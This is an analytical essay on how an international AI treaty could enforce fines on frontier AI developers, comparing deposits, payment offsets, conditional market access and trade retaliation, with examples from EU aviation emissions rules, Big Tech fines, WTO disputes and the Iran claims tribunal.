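American courts normally refuse to enforce fines imposed by other countries. If a French supplier wins a judgment against a New York company over an unpaid bill, a New York court will usually enforce it, but not a fine imposed on the same company by the French state. The US Supreme Court stated the principle in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." English courts follow a similar rule. Most American states' laws on foreign judgments expressly exclude fines and taxes, as does the main international convention on the subject, signed at The Hague in 2019, which covers only civil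 and commercial matters.

Courts see punishment as a use of government power, and no state may use that power on another's territory without consent. The rule against enforcing foreign fines also keeps judges out of diplomacy. Without it, a court would have to decide which foreign laws deserved its help, and would offend a friendly government whenever it refused. Few people would want an American court to collect another country's fine on a newspaper for criticising that country's president.

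Governments can agree to change the rule, as the Law of the Sea convention does for rulings of its seabed chamber. An AI treaty could do the same and let national courts check only that the developer had a fair hearing. But a promise in the treaty might not be enough. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that American courts did not have to apply a judgment of the International Court of Justice unless Congress had passed a law requiring it. The AI treaty should therefore take effect for a state only after that state has passed the necessary law.

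A regulator can collect a fine without going to a foreign court if the developer has assets or customers in the regulator's country. It can seize bank accounts and buildings there, and it can ask a court to order local customers to pay the regulator what they owe the developer. If European customers paid the hypothetical developer $4 billion a year, redirecting those payments would recover a $6 billion fine in eighteen months. The developer could prevent this by no longer serving Europe, but it would lose that revenue.

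The authority can also penalise the customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. The police could not claim to be outside Swedish law. Such penalties reduce the income from a forbidden model but do not affect one that its developer uses only internally.

### When a government defends its companies

In January 2012 the EU extended its carbon market to every flight that landed at or left an EU airport. Foreign airlines had to surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted over the whole journey, including outside Europe. An airline would owe €100 for each missing allowance, would still have to surrender the allowance, and could lose the right to fly to the EU if it kept refusing. The EU's highest court had upheld the scheme a month earlier.

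The EU controlled the airports, so it had a way to collect that Clearview's regulators lacked. But China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and Airbus said that China was holding up aircraft orders worth billions of dollars. The US Congress passed a law that let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply. An airline could then have had to break either American or European law.

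In November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from other continents, to make room for talks on a global scheme. Airlines did not have to surrender their first allowances until April 2013, so the EU backed down before any of them owed a fine for an intercontinental flight. It kept the charge for flights within Europe, and in 2013 it named eight Chinese and two Indian airlines that had not complied. Their fines came to about €2.4 million.

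The threat to Airbus was effective because the company had nothing to do with the dispute and had influence with several European governments. A state defending an AI developer could likewise choose a target in any industry.

The EU has resisted US pressure for longer over its fines on American technology companies. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation. That December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, and the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. In the summer of 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers could direct users to cheaper offers, according to Anadolu's *Major fines, lawsuits against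 Big Tech over AI and data practices*. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

These fines were small for the companies fined. The €890 million was about 0.25 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue, and the law allowed up to 10 percent. American pressure may have kept the amount down, although nobody outside the Commission can know. To deter the invented developer from its forbidden run, a fine would have to take 30 percent of its revenue, and its government would probably react more strongly to a fine that large.

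The United States has also announced that it will join X's court challenge to its fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. An AI treaty should encourage this kind of legal challenge by giving the developer's home state a right to be heard before the tribunal. A government that argues its case and loses may still reject the result, but it has less excuse for doing so.

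### Why a fine needs another threat behind it

If a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) breaks the rules and won't change its policy, the WTO can allow the injured member to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The WTO doesn't fine states. In *Tariff Retaliation Versus Financial Compensation in the Enforcement of International Trade Agreements*, Limão and Saggi (2008) asked whether fines would work better.

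They found that fines compensate the injured country better than tariffs do, because tariffs damage trade on both sides while a fine only moves money from one government to the other. But the offender has to agree to pay, and it will do so only if the fine is no greater than what it would lose from retaliation. That loss is therefore the most a state can suffer for cheating, whether or not the agreement has fines. If retaliation is the only threat behind a fine, the fine cannot make states cooperate more than retaliation alone would.

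Suppose a state gains $8 billion from breaking an agreement, and retaliation would cost it $5 billion. It breaks the agreement and accepts the retaliation. If the agreement adds a $9 billion fine, the state refuses to pay and is no worse off than it would be without the fine. A $4 billion fine would be worth paying to avoid retaliation, but it would not have deterred the breach.

Small countries do badly under both systems because they cannot do much damage by retaliating. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 the WTO allowed it to impose up to $21 million a year in retaliation, but the United States kept the restrictions.

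The United States has sometimes paid the injured country instead of changing its policy. It paid Brazil about $147 million a year from 2010, and another $300 million in 2014, to avoid retaliation that the WTO had authorised over American cotton subsidies. In an earlier copyright dispute, a WTO panel ruled in 2000 against an American law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years, left the law as it was, and then stopped paying.

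Limão and Saggi also consider bonds, sums that countries deposit in advance with a third party. An offender can't refuse to pay a bond, because it no longer has the money. The penalty then doesn't depend on R, so a small country's complaint can cost a large offender as much as a powerful country's would.

### How deposits work

Gerber and Wichardt (2009) modeled a version of this idea in two stages in *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. In the first, each member decides whether to pay a deposit. If anyone declines, the others get their money back and there is no agreement. If everyone pays, each member then decides whether to contribute its share to the common project. Members that contribute get their deposits back, and the rest forfeit theirs.

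In a simple example, four states have 10 units of money each, and every unit a state contributes is worth 0.4 units to each of the four. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with 16. But a state that keeps its 10 while the other three contribute ends up with 22. Each state is therefore tempted to keep its money, and if they all do, each ends up with 10.

A deposit of more than 6 removes the temptation to cheat, because a state that cheats ends up with less than 16. States also have reason to pay the deposit, since a single refusal would leave everyone with 10. If a state cheats, the holder of the deposits only has to keep its money, and nobody has to take further action to punish it.

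The rule that everyone must join protects each state from being bound while a rival is not, but it also lets one state block the agreement by refusing to join. For an AI treaty, it would make sense to require deposits from the states with most of the world's frontier computing power and let smaller states join later.

Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested deposits in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. Participants played in groups for real money, and each chose between keeping money and contributing to something that benefited the whole group. Deposits, returned only to members who kept their promises, helped groups form agreements and stick to them. This supports the model's account of the incentives. But the experimenters could see every contribution and held all the money, so the result is weak evidence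 of how deposits would work when breaches are hidden or a state tries to get its deposit back.

The United States and Iran used a similar arrangement despite their hostility. In 1981, as part of the deal that freed American hostages in Tehran, $1 billion of Iran's money went into an account in the Netherlands to pay any awards a tribunal made to American claimants. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion. In the early 1990s, however, Iran let the account fall below the minimum, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its promise. The money already in the account was safe, but topping it up depended on Iran's willingness to pay, so an AI treaty should require the full deposit at the start.

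### A deposit for the invented developer

A deposit would have to be as large as the fine to deter the hypothetical developer's forbidden run. It would need to be more than $6 billion, or about $6.7 billion if honest developers have a 5 percent chance of losing their deposits by mistake. That is a third of the developer's annual revenue.

The deposit costs an honest developer much less than that. Suppose the deposit earns 4 percent a year in government bonds and the developer could have earned 10 percent by investing in its own business. It gives up 6 percent of $6.7 billion, or about $400 million a year. The risk of losing the deposit by mistake costs it another $335 million on average. The developer would rather stay outside unless membership is worth about $735 million more to it than the cost of following the rules.

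The treaty can reduce that burden. If the home state's courts could reliably collect $4 billion, the deposit would have to cover only the remaining $2.7 billion. The treaty could also accept a bank's guarantee instead of cash. At a fee of 1 percent, guaranteeing the whole $6.7 billion would cost $67 million a year. The bank should be outside the developer's home state, because a government could forbid its own banks to pay.

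The treaty should require the deposit from every company that operates more than a certain number of AI chips, rather than tie it to declared training runs. A developer that plans a secret run won't declare it, so it would never pay the deposit. The agency should also hold the money for a year or two after a company gives up its chips, so inspectors have time to find earlier breaches.

Deposits by states would be harder to arrange. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and even Switzerland, traditionally neutral, took part. China would be unlikely to leave tens of billions of dollars in any country that might freeze the money in a dispute over Taiwan. The parties could divide the money between several central banks, some friendly to each side, and let only a tribunal order its release or forfeiture, but each side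 would still have to trust banks friendly to the other with part of its deposit.

### Comparing the ways to collect

| Method | Who must act | How fast | If a powerful party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The holder, after a ruling | Days | The holder still has the money, if the treaty delays refunds |
| Offset | A body that owes the offender money | By the next payment | It ends when the payments end |
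| Conditional market access | Regulators in the countries where the developer sells | Weeks, or longer if many countries must agree | It continues, because it rests on those countries' own laws |
| Retaliation | The injured governments | Months or years | It continues, but the other side can retaliate too |

The EU collected its fines on Poland and Hungary by offset, deducting them from money it owed those countries, but an AI agency would probably owe the United States and China nothing. Deposits are the fastest method and need the fewest decisions during a crisis. They require the most trust at the start, when the parties may have little. Conditional market access takes longer to organise but doesn't need the offender's consent at any stage.

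A powerful state can also leave the agreement instead of paying. Under general treaty law, it still owes what it owed before it left, but there may be no way to make it pay. The state will compare the fine with the cost of leaving. If staying is worth $50 billion to it, it will pay a $10 billion fine but not a $60 billion one. If the agency already holds a $30 billion deposit that the state would lose whether it stays or leaves, the state has only $30 billion of the $60 billion fine left to pay, so staying becomes the better choice.

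Finke recommends requiring states to give four months' notice before leaving an agreement on frontier AI. He chose that period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members might need to respond quickly if an outsider began to catch up. Most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites require longer notice. A tribunal would need much more than four months to decide a contested case, so a state could give notice as soon as inspectors found something and leave before the ruling. The treaty could keep the short notice period but hold the state's deposit until every case about its earlier conduct was over.

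Making it much harder to leave an agreement might backfire. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and he warns that a state with no acceptable way to leave is more likely to break the agreement. If a state leaves openly, the others at least know what is happening, which they wouldn't if it broke the agreement in secret.

### A developer with a superpower behind it

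If the United States or China refuses to help collect a fine from one of its developers, other countries can still close their markets. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as countries that could act together. Their combined economy is roughly the size of the United States economy.

Suppose the invented developer earns 30 percent of its revenue, or $6 billion a year, in those countries, and keeps half of that after paying to run the models. Refusing to pay a $6 billion fine would then cost it $3 billion a year, so it would do better to pay if it expected the countries to keep it out for more than two years. A single country that provides 3 percent of the developer's revenue could threaten only $300 million a year, and refusing would take twenty years to cost as much as the fine.

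The coalition's rules should make exclusion automatic once a fine is overdue. If each government had to decide separately, the developer's home state could pressure them one at a time. The members could also agree to share any losses from retaliation, so that one exporter, like Airbus in 2012, didn't bear them alone.

American developers would be the easiest to hurt in this way because they sell so much abroad, but their government could forbid all of them to pay, as it was ready to do with its airlines. The coalition would then have to back down or give up every leading American model at once. Hospitals and companies that relied on those models would press their governments to back down unless they could switch to another supplier within a few weeks. To make its threat credible, the coalition would have to fund those alternatives in advance.

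A Chinese developer that earned nearly all its money at home would lose little if foreign markets closed to it. If it also published its models for anyone to download, foreign companies could keep using them without paying the developer, leaving no payments to intercept. Enforcers could then collect a fine only from a deposit the developer had made in advance or through China's own courts.
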